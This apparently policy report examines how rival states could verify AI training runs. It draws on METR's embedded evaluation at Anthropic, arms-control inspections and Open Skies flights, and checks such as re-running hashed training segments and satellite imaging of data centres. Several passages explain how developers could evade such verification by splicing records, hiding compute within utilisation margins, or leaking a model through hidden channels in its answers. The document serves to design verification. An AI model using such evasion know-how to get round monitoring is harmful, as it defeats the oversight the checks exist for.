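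METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for training runs to finish, and many of their extra experiments lead nowhere. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

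METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was getting more out of its computing power, so a foreign government that knew the exact size of each of its training runs could have missed the change. METR found the change by combining internal test scores with interviews and research data. This is the strongest argument for adding observers to a regime that relies on notices alone.

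### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed evidence, and it listed the subjects it could not discuss. But readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

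Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. The reason is plausible, since an estimate of how much a new training method helps would show competitors which methods are worth pursuing. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed only such information. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could give legislators the full version without making it public.

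Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between safety research and work on more capable models. The logs that an observer of a training run would need contain similar information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly.

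METR depends on its hosts in other ways. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR has repeatedly contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's public August risk report estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July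 models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version could not have made that comparison.

### Auditors, release reviews and resident evaluators

Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October, while METR's assessment was still under way. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). As before, Anthropic can require redactions. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

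Outside auditors are also due to start work at other companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

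*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. An audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its procedures. An auditor could find a developer's record-keeping excellent and never compare the records with what the developer told another government about a training run.

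Governments review some models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models. These reviews are voluntary, unlike the access that Senator Warner's proposals would give the National Security Agency. But if ARI is right that the administration regularly blocks releases, a company would find it hard to refuse a review.

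METR has done similar work without government powers, but an outsider may get little time. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all provided by Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Such a review also comes after most of the training, whereas observers during the run could raise a concern while the developer was still deciding how to continue.

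In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

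The length of the wait would determine how much evaluators could do. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic and published its results a week later. A similar study would just fit into a 90-day wait, but a 60-day wait would let the company start using the new model before the evaluators had finished. Evaluators already inside the company would need less time, since they would know its systems and staff.

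David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection has some force against compulsory evaluators, because Anthropic already has them and a new competitor would have to start from nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying the rule only to the largest developers. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would delay whichever company had just built a much stronger model, quite possibly Anthropic.

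### Observers from a rival state

All these evaluators and auditors are domestic or work at the company's invitation, and none reports to a rival state. A Chinese official can read only the version of METR's assessment that Anthropic approved for its competitors. By contrast, under the Vienna Document, Russian officers could watch a NATO exercise and report directly to Moscow.

The two systems also protect secrets at different stages. The host of a military exercise decides where observers may go but cannot edit their reports. Anthropic showed METR a great deal and then limited what METR could publish. That method would not work with a foreign government's observers, because the host could not stop them from telling their own government what they had learned. The host would have to withhold sensitive information from the start, so foreign observers would see much less than METR did.

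A limited visit could still be useful. Foreign observers could hear a briefing, see the daily compute totals and learn whether the model had passed agreed safety tests, without seeing the network design, the training data or any measurements of new methods. If the logs were accurate, observers could establish that a run roughly matched its notice. They would probably not detect an acceleration like the one at Anthropic, since METR needed the company's most sensitive research data to judge it.

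Alternatively, an independent evaluator could examine everything and give foreign governments short answers to questions they had agreed with the host in advance. It could confirm, for example, that the run had used no more than 10²⁷ FLOP and that no second large run was taking place at the site. Foreign governments would need a say in choosing the evaluator, because China would have little reason to trust an American organisation that Anthropic had invited, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. The evaluator would also need a guaranteed right to the compute records, so that a host could not cancel that part of the work halfway through.

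## Inspections and technical checks of a declared run

The host of an observer visit largely decides what its guests see. The Vienna Document therefore also gives each state the right to inspect another's territory at short notice. The inspecting state picks an area where a notifiable exercise is taking place, or where it believes one is. The host must admit the team unless it has already filled its yearly quota of inspections or the visit is prevented by an emergency beyond its control, which it must explain in detail.

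Under the OSCE's 1999 text, up to four inspectors from as many as three states may spend 48 hours in the area. They can inspect it from the ground, the air or both, split into two groups, and return to the same place as often as they like. They can also ask unit commanders there for briefings. The host provides vehicles and lodging and normally pays for them. Within 14 days, the inspecting state must send a report to every OSCE state, so countries that took no part in the inspection also learn the result.

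The host may keep inspectors out of sensitive points, defence installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, so an inspector can count tanks but has no right to enter them. To prevent abuse, the text requires restricted areas to be as few and as small as possible. A host may not close off land where notifiable exercises can take place, except for certain small installations.

Evaluation visits, which check the annual data exchange, take place at a unit's normal base and have a separate quota.

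| | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a state must accept | Three a year | One a year for every 60 units or part of 60, up to 15 a year and two a month |
| Visits from the same state | One a year | One-fifth of the quota, or one a year if the quota is below five |
| Notice before the team enters the country | 36 hours to five days | Five to seven days |
| Time for the host to reply | 24 hours | 48 hours |

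The 2011 version kept these figures, though the OSCE notes that it improved some procedures. States carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012, according to an encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*. If all 57 current participating states filled their inspection quotas, there would be 171 inspections a year.

### How a small quota deters false declarations

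Random evaluation visits would expose widespread falsification fairly soon but could miss a few false entries for years. A state with 600 units has to accept only ten visits a year. If it had falsified the entries for ten units, visitors choosing units at random would have about a 16 per cent chance of reaching a false entry in the first year and about 40 per cent over three years. If it had falsified 60 entries, the chance would be about 65 per cent in the first year.

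Visitors can improve these odds by using satellite photographs or other intelligence to choose a unit whose entry looks doubtful. The host learns their choice only about a week before they arrive, so it must either keep all 600 entries accurate or be ready to move tanks to any of its bases within days, which other states might notice. Being caught would also harm the host more than the one false entry helped it, because other states would start to doubt the remaining 599.

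Quotas can also protect a dishonest host. A host has to accept only three inspections a year, so three of its allies could use them all in January. An AI regime could prevent this by reserving part of each quota for states outside the host's alliance. It would also need to set the number of visits differently, because countries have far fewer large data centres than military units. One visit for every 60 sites might mean a single visit a year, so allowing at least one inspection for each notifiable run would make more sense.

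### The limits of an inspection at a data centre

A notice period of 36 hours works for armies because a division cannot move out of its training area overnight without leaving traces. But an AI developer can stop a program, delete its files and start another within minutes, so inspectors who arrived the next day would, like observers on a tour, learn little beyond the number and type of chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected the same difficulty. They thought that visits to data centres would probably reveal an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. The visits are one of ten methods they describe, which they group by how much cooperation each requires:

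- A state can use remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence without the other side's consent.
- It needs the other side's permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- It needs agreed rules on chip design before chips can report their own location or unauthorised use.

Wasil and colleagues give an example of how a state could evade each method that needs no consent, and recommend combining methods so that one can detect what another misses. The most direct check of a declared run is to repeat part of the computation.

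### Recording and re-running a training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking training runs, and most later designs draw on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's central idea: the developer keeps records of the run, and a verifier, which could be another state or an international body, re-runs randomly chosen segments to see whether they produce the recorded results.

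The steps below apply this idea to the earlier invented run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 146 days.

The verifier first counts and identifies the chips. Four inspectors could not open all 12,500 eight-chip servers in 48 hours, but they could examine 300 at random and compare them with the site's entry in the chip register. If all 300 matched, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the servers differed from the declaration. They could then install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. In their 2024 report for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart thought that states could start such physical inspections immediately.

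During the run, the developer records what the chips compute. It logs the code, the training data and the chips in use, and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The work between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. With a checkpoint every half hour, the run has 7,008 segments.

The developer could falsify its own logs, so the verifier may also want network taps, which copy data as it passes between servers. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single server-level tap would copy around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to save random samples or process the data immediately.

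The developer then commits to its records without revealing them. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing even one number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The developer gives the verifier the hashes and keeps the files. If it later hands over an altered checkpoint, the checkpoint's hash will not match the one the verifier already has.

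The verifier chooses which segments to check only after receiving the hashes, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training of scientific models, enforces this order. It combines the hashes of many checkpoints into one and publishes the combined hash on a shared ledger. It then selects the segments using a random number generated after the developer made its commitment.

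For each chosen segment, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the code and the training data. The verifier checks the files against their hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint recorded at the end of the segment. The verifier does this on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have secured.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype for the recording stage. Engineers submit a training job to a platform, which trains the model and produces a signed record with hashes of the files. Anyone who receives the model can check whether somebody has altered it or its record. The prototype handles fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images, a far smaller task than a run on 100,000 chips. It also depends on the platform being trustworthy, which rival states could not assume.

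### How many segments to check

Suppose 5 per cent of the segments are false. A randomly chosen segment then has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, and the chance that 60 random choices are all genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The table shows how the result changes with the share of false segments.

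| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 14 |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 6 per cent | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to find a false segment depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. Sixty checks work about as well for 7,000 segments as for 7 million. But the same percentage represents more computation in a larger run. In the hypothetical run, 5 per cent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model, and 1 per cent is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

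The computing time needed for the checks depends on the length of the segments. Checking a half-hour segment from a run on 100,000 chips takes 50,000 chip-hours, so 60 checks would take 3 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the run and would cost about $6 million at $2 an hour per chip. But a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 125 days to do the work. With one-minute segments, it could finish in about four days.

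Shorter segments require more storage. If each checkpoint took up 10 terabytes, saving one every minute for 146 days would produce about 2 million terabytes. SciCheck avoids this by drawing segments as the run proceeds and letting the developer delete the rest. If the verifier drew one segment a day, the developer would never have to store much more than a day's checkpoints, or about 14,400 terabytes. The verifier would make 146 checks over the run, each taking the trusted cluster less than two hours.

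The calculation is valid only if re-running a false segment always reveals it. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways this could fail. A developer might join genuine records from different runs, so that only the few segments at the joins are false. With one such join in 7,008 segments, 60 random checks would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The remedy is to apply a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters, and to fully re-run only the random sample.

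A developer might also arrange its code or data to reproduce a chosen result without doing the declared training. The verifier could make this harder by requiring random starting parameters and a random order for the training data, and by checking whether the code is structured like normal training. Researchers have tested some of these defences on a limited scale, but nobody has shown that they would stop every attempt.

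Random ordering also does not suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during training. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning took almost a third of the compute up to distillation. For that stage, the verifier would need to regenerate the model's attempts as well as re-run the training on them.

### Accounting for all the chip time

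Even a perfect re-run proves only that the declared run took place. The developer could have trained another model on the same chips at other times, so the verifier must also check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip time.

In the invented run, 100,000 chips running for 146 days provide about 350 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared work accounts for 340 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining 10 million chip-hours would be enough for 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU threshold but about a seventh of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regime with a threshold of 10²⁶ could accept the gap, especially if repairs explained part of it.

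The developer could hide extra work by exaggerating how much time the declared run needed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the hardware, the software and the type of work. If the developer declared 30 per cent utilisation when the chips had actually achieved 40, a quarter of the chip time would be free for something else. The verifier could time the segments it re-ran and use sensors to check whether the chips drew more power than the declared work required. Baker and colleagues expect fairly wide margins of error from sensors, which is acceptable for a regime that looks for very large runs.

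Cloud providers already have some of the necessary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they use the hardware formula to calculate each customer's training compute. Twice a year, they would report the totals to the US Commerce Department or accredited auditors, with billing records as evidence. The totals would help identify a customer who had split a run among several providers. However, the reports would come too late to help during most runs. The invented run, for example, could start and finish between two reports.

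Other researchers have tried to recognise training from outside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites programs that used data such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such methods would work well against a state trying to disguise its training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this more demanding case. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a graphics processor drew while it was idle, answering queries or training. A program learned the normal pattern for idling and answering queries, and raised an alarm when the current deviated from it. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden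 training with declared work, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

These are strong results for a laboratory test, but the false alarms would be a problem at scale. The program raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to respond to patterns across many chips and ignore single alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the program could later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault.

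Such a monitor would be most useful for chips that a developer has declared as serving customers. It would be less useful for the declared run, because its chips are supposed to be training.

### Managed access

To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the model's parameters, code and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Arms control treaties handle similar conflicts through managed access, rules that let a host shield secrets while answering the inspector's question. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992) sets out such rules for the CFE Treaty. The host may cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors need permission to photograph sensitive points.

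Covering sensitive objects during an inspection works for tanks because an inspector can recognise a tank under a cover or confirm that a covered object is too small to be one. Hiding a model's parameters, however, would make it impossible to re-run the training. Instead, the host has to let a trusted computer use the secret information, while controlling what leaves that computer.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the trusted cluster between the verifier and the host. The verifier would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust their results, while the host would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. Because the host's secrets would enter the room, its guards would search people on their way out, block radio signals and limit outgoing data to a short answer, such as whether a segment passed.

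Such a room would be expensive to set up and run, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The alternative is confidential computing, a security feature that lets a chip process encrypted data with an approved program and sign the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues think determined attackers could probably break current versions. Rival states would also have to trust the company that designed the chips, which for China would often mean trusting an American company.

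In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. All data entering or leaving a data centre would pass through a device that computes hashes, and only the hashes would go to the verifier. Supporters have called this approach the Glass Perimeter because optical fibre separates each side's electronics from the other's.

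A passive optical splitter would send the host a copy of everything that the verifier received. The splitter has no electronics to tamper with, so the host could confirm that the message contained only hashes. The host would store the original data. The verifier could later choose a hash and require the host to send the matching data to a sealed facility, where a computer would re-run the work. If the verifier checked 3,200 random records, it would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false reports making up 0.1 per cent of the total.

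The design mainly covers the traffic between a model and its customers, and it would not stop a developer from secretly training a second model inside the building. It is meant to prevent the developer from taking the results out unnoticed. That would work well against the theft or secret release of a large model, but less well if the developer only wanted a short result, such as the answer to a research question.

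Larger leaks are also possible. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in its models' ordinary answers, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is possible because a verifier cannot always reproduce a model's answers exactly, a problem that also affects the re-running of training segments.

### Computations that do not repeat exactly

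Two runs of the same training segment can end with slightly different parameters even when no one has cheated. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform an enormous number of additions, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of chips that share the work.

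Rounding differences would certainly arise if a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips repeated the work of 100,000, so the verifier could allow a small difference between the repeated result and the recorded one. SciCheck compares the size of that difference with how far the parameters moved during the segment. If the parameters moved a great deal and the two results are close, the difference is probably due to rounding. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of false records. But a wider tolerance gives a dishonest developer more room to falsify records.

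Another approach is to make the computation repeat exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already produce bit-for-bit identical answers from a finished model if the hardware, the software and the number of queries processed together stay the same. They also point to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model whose developer published software in April 2026 that makes computations repeat exactly, apparently with little loss of speed. This suggests that exact repetition would be practical for developers of very large models.

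Exact repetition creates a problem of trust, because the verifier needs the same type of chip as the host. A Chinese verifier would have to re-run an American model on American chips, and might suspect that their designer had built in a hidden function. The verifier could instead simulate the host's chips in software it trusted. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would require about 10,000 times as much computation, which would make it feasible only for tiny samples.

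### Six layers and their readiness

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and sorted the possible checks into six layers. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure such things as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others, so a state that evaded the sensors could still be reported by its own engineers.

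Large models involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A state could reduce the risk of leaks by using a small, closely watched team, and this will become easier as AI takes over more engineering work. Checks that rely on staff may therefore be most useful in the next few years, while technical checks are still being developed.

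| Check | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Access to the site | Could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Regular, protected contact with staff | Needs little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues, but its reliability is uncertain |
| Re-running segments | Saved checkpoints, repeatable computation and a trusted cluster | Methods exist for smaller models; a cluster that rival states both trust still has to be built |
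| Hashing all traffic at the site's boundary | Taps on every outside connection and guards against other ways out | Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Tamper-resistant devices for a very large number of chips | Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take less than two years to design and test |
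| Security features inside chips | Much more secure designs, and perhaps the replacement of existing chips | Current features are probably too weak to stop a state |

The estimates of a few months and under two years are both for a first working design. Installing the devices across an industry would take longer. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing vulnerable chips with 4 million new H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

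Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They also argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They considered a simple limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering customers' questions but not for training efficiently with other groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would reduce the number of chips on which a developer could hide another run, though it would not verify the declared one.

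The 2026 experiments made several parts of a verification system look more practical, including monitoring electric current and re-running segments of training. There has been much less progress on the trusted cluster needed for the re-runs. States could test such a cluster without a treaty by using it to re-run the training of a small model whose secrets neither side would mind losing. Each government could then have its own experts try to deceive the system before anyone relied on it for a large run.

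### Undeclared sites

None of these checks would reveal a training run at a data centre the verifier did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. A smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces in public records.

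Public information shows who owns most frontier AI chips, but not where most of them are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments with access to sales records and intelligence could find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, had no known owner.

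Whether a hidden site matters depends on the notification threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of that size would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If the threshold were 10²⁶, that risk could be acceptable for now, since a leading developer could do the same work in days. If states lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, the hidden cluster could reach it in about a month.

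A state could also connect several hidden sites over long distances. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They would therefore rather track chips than search for buildings, and would start tracking at the factory, as MIRI's draft treaty also proposes. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If the tracking worked perfectly, states would only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

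Inspectors could also look for hidden rooms at known sites. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the design of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction. For unknown sites, the most useful model is the Vienna Document, which lets a state inspect any area where it believes a notifiable exercise is under way, even if the host has declared nothing there. If an AI regime limited inspections to registered data centres, a dishonest state would have a good reason to leave its most important one off the register.

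## Observation from aircraft and satellites

Inspectors can visit an undeclared data centre only if someone has found it, and a very large building is easiest to look for from above. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members observe each other's territory together, using aircraft that the host has examined, and both sides keep the pictures. The United States and Russia have left the treaty, but its procedures are still the most detailed model for shared observation from the air.

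### An Open Skies flight

Each member has a yearly quota of flights it must accept and another of flights it may make. The treaty required the United States to accept up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus together to accept the same number. Germany, France, Britain and Italy each had to accept up to 12, and Portugal up to two. No state may make more flights than it must accept, or use more than half of another state's quota. Members negotiate every autumn who may fly over whom, so a host's allies cannot use up its quota in January, as they can with Vienna Document inspections.

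A flight follows a fixed timetable.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | The observing state notifies the host and all other members |
| Within 24 hours of the notice | The host replies and says whether it will supply the aircraft itself |
| After arrival | The host inspects the visiting aircraft and its sensors |
| At least 24 hours before take-off | The observing state hands over its exact route |
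| Within four hours of receiving the route | The host accepts it or proposes changes |
| Within 96 hours of arrival | The flight must be over |
| Within seven days of the team's departure | All members receive a report on the flight |

The host therefore has at least three days' warning of a visit but may learn the route only a day before take-off. It can ask for changes because of bad weather, a problem at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it cannot exclude any part of its territory from the flight. The Congressional Research Service (2017) noted that Russia had recently flown over the Washington area and over Bedminster, New Jersey, where President Trump owns a golf club. The aircraft may not circle over one spot and must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty.

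The treaty also limits how much detail the sensors can record. Photographic and video cameras may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors, which record heat, and three metres for radar. Every member may help certify each type of aircraft and its sensors, and the aircraft must fly high enough to respect the limits. The Heritage Foundation's *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*, written while the United States was still a member, said that members had so far certified only photographic equipment.

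The host sends at least two monitors and an interpreter on the flight, and on larger aircraft another monitor for each sensor control station. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the observation route, and only someone outside the aircraft can remove the covers. The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. Afterwards, both sides watch as the film or tape goes into a sealed container. The host receives a copy of the film or tape, and any other member can buy one.

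According to the OSCE's *Open Skies*, treaty members had made 836 flights by December 2011, although most members had no suitable aircraft and borrowed one. The Congressional Research Service (2019) put the total at 1,500 by early October 2019, or roughly 85 a year since the treaty took effect.

### Why states with satellites still took part

American and Russian satellites could already photograph the tanks and airfields seen on Open Skies Treaty flights. But governments keep the abilities of their spy satellites secret, so they can rarely publish the pictures. In *Turbulence in arms control*, Lavikainen (2020) considered open sharing the treaty's most significant advantage. Members made 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine and could share what they found with one another.

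A government can dismiss an embarrassing satellite picture as a fake. This is harder with an Open Skies picture, because the government's own officers were on board the aircraft and it has a copy. An article for the European Leadership Network (2019) argued that this certainty about a picture's origin could not be replicated elsewhere. When members began using digital cameras, they converted the images to an agreed format and permanently deleted the original files, so that nobody could alter them later.

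Flights could also show political support. On 6 December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian ships near the Kerch Strait, an American aircraft flew over Ukraine with observers from seven countries, including Canada, Germany, Romania and Ukraine. The United States presumably had better pictures from its satellites, but a flight could carry officers from other countries.

Countries without satellites had a more basic reason to take part: they could get pictures without asking a larger ally. Finland flew every year, particularly over Russia. Lavikainen warned that if Russia left too, NATO's European members would depend even more on American intelligence and countries outside NATO would lose an important source of information.

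Commercial satellites have weakened this argument. The Stimson Center pointed out that anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. Aircraft can still photograph the ground from below the clouds. This matters when an army may move before the sky clears, but much less for a data centre, which stays in place and can be photographed later. An AI agreement would therefore gain little from aircraft with ordinary cameras. The jointly checked sensors and the shared record are the parts of Open Skies worth copying.

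### What a data centre looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form neat rows beside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In China, the substation is often in its own building, but cables still come out of it.

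Analysts can also follow construction. At Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, images showed workers clearing land in February 2025. By September, 121 cooling units were in place, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first large group of chips to October. Anyone who had watched the site from the start would have had about eight months' warning of the new capacity, compared with the 42 days' notice required by the Vienna Document. The images would not have shown which models the company planned to train there.

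The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well satellite images could be used to check companies' claims. One of its two cases was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Khazna had also first promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

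The other case was Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis. The operator had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This is close to what a treaty would need, since outsiders compared a written limit with photographs and the operator changed its behaviour.

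Both sites were already well known, and the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's tracking project, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods. It shows that images can be used to check claims about a known site, but expresses doubt that they are a good way to find unknown data centres. Epoch AI has had some success when it knew roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

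### From cooling units to training compute

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an idea of how much power a site can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate the capacity of a unit from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

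IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Power estimates based on a data center's cooling equipment include an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity.

Other estimates have been less successful. The Federation of American Scientists reports a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus 1, whose published capacity was 300 megawatts. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. But it adjusted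 the cooling model to fit some of the sites it used to measure the errors, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs.

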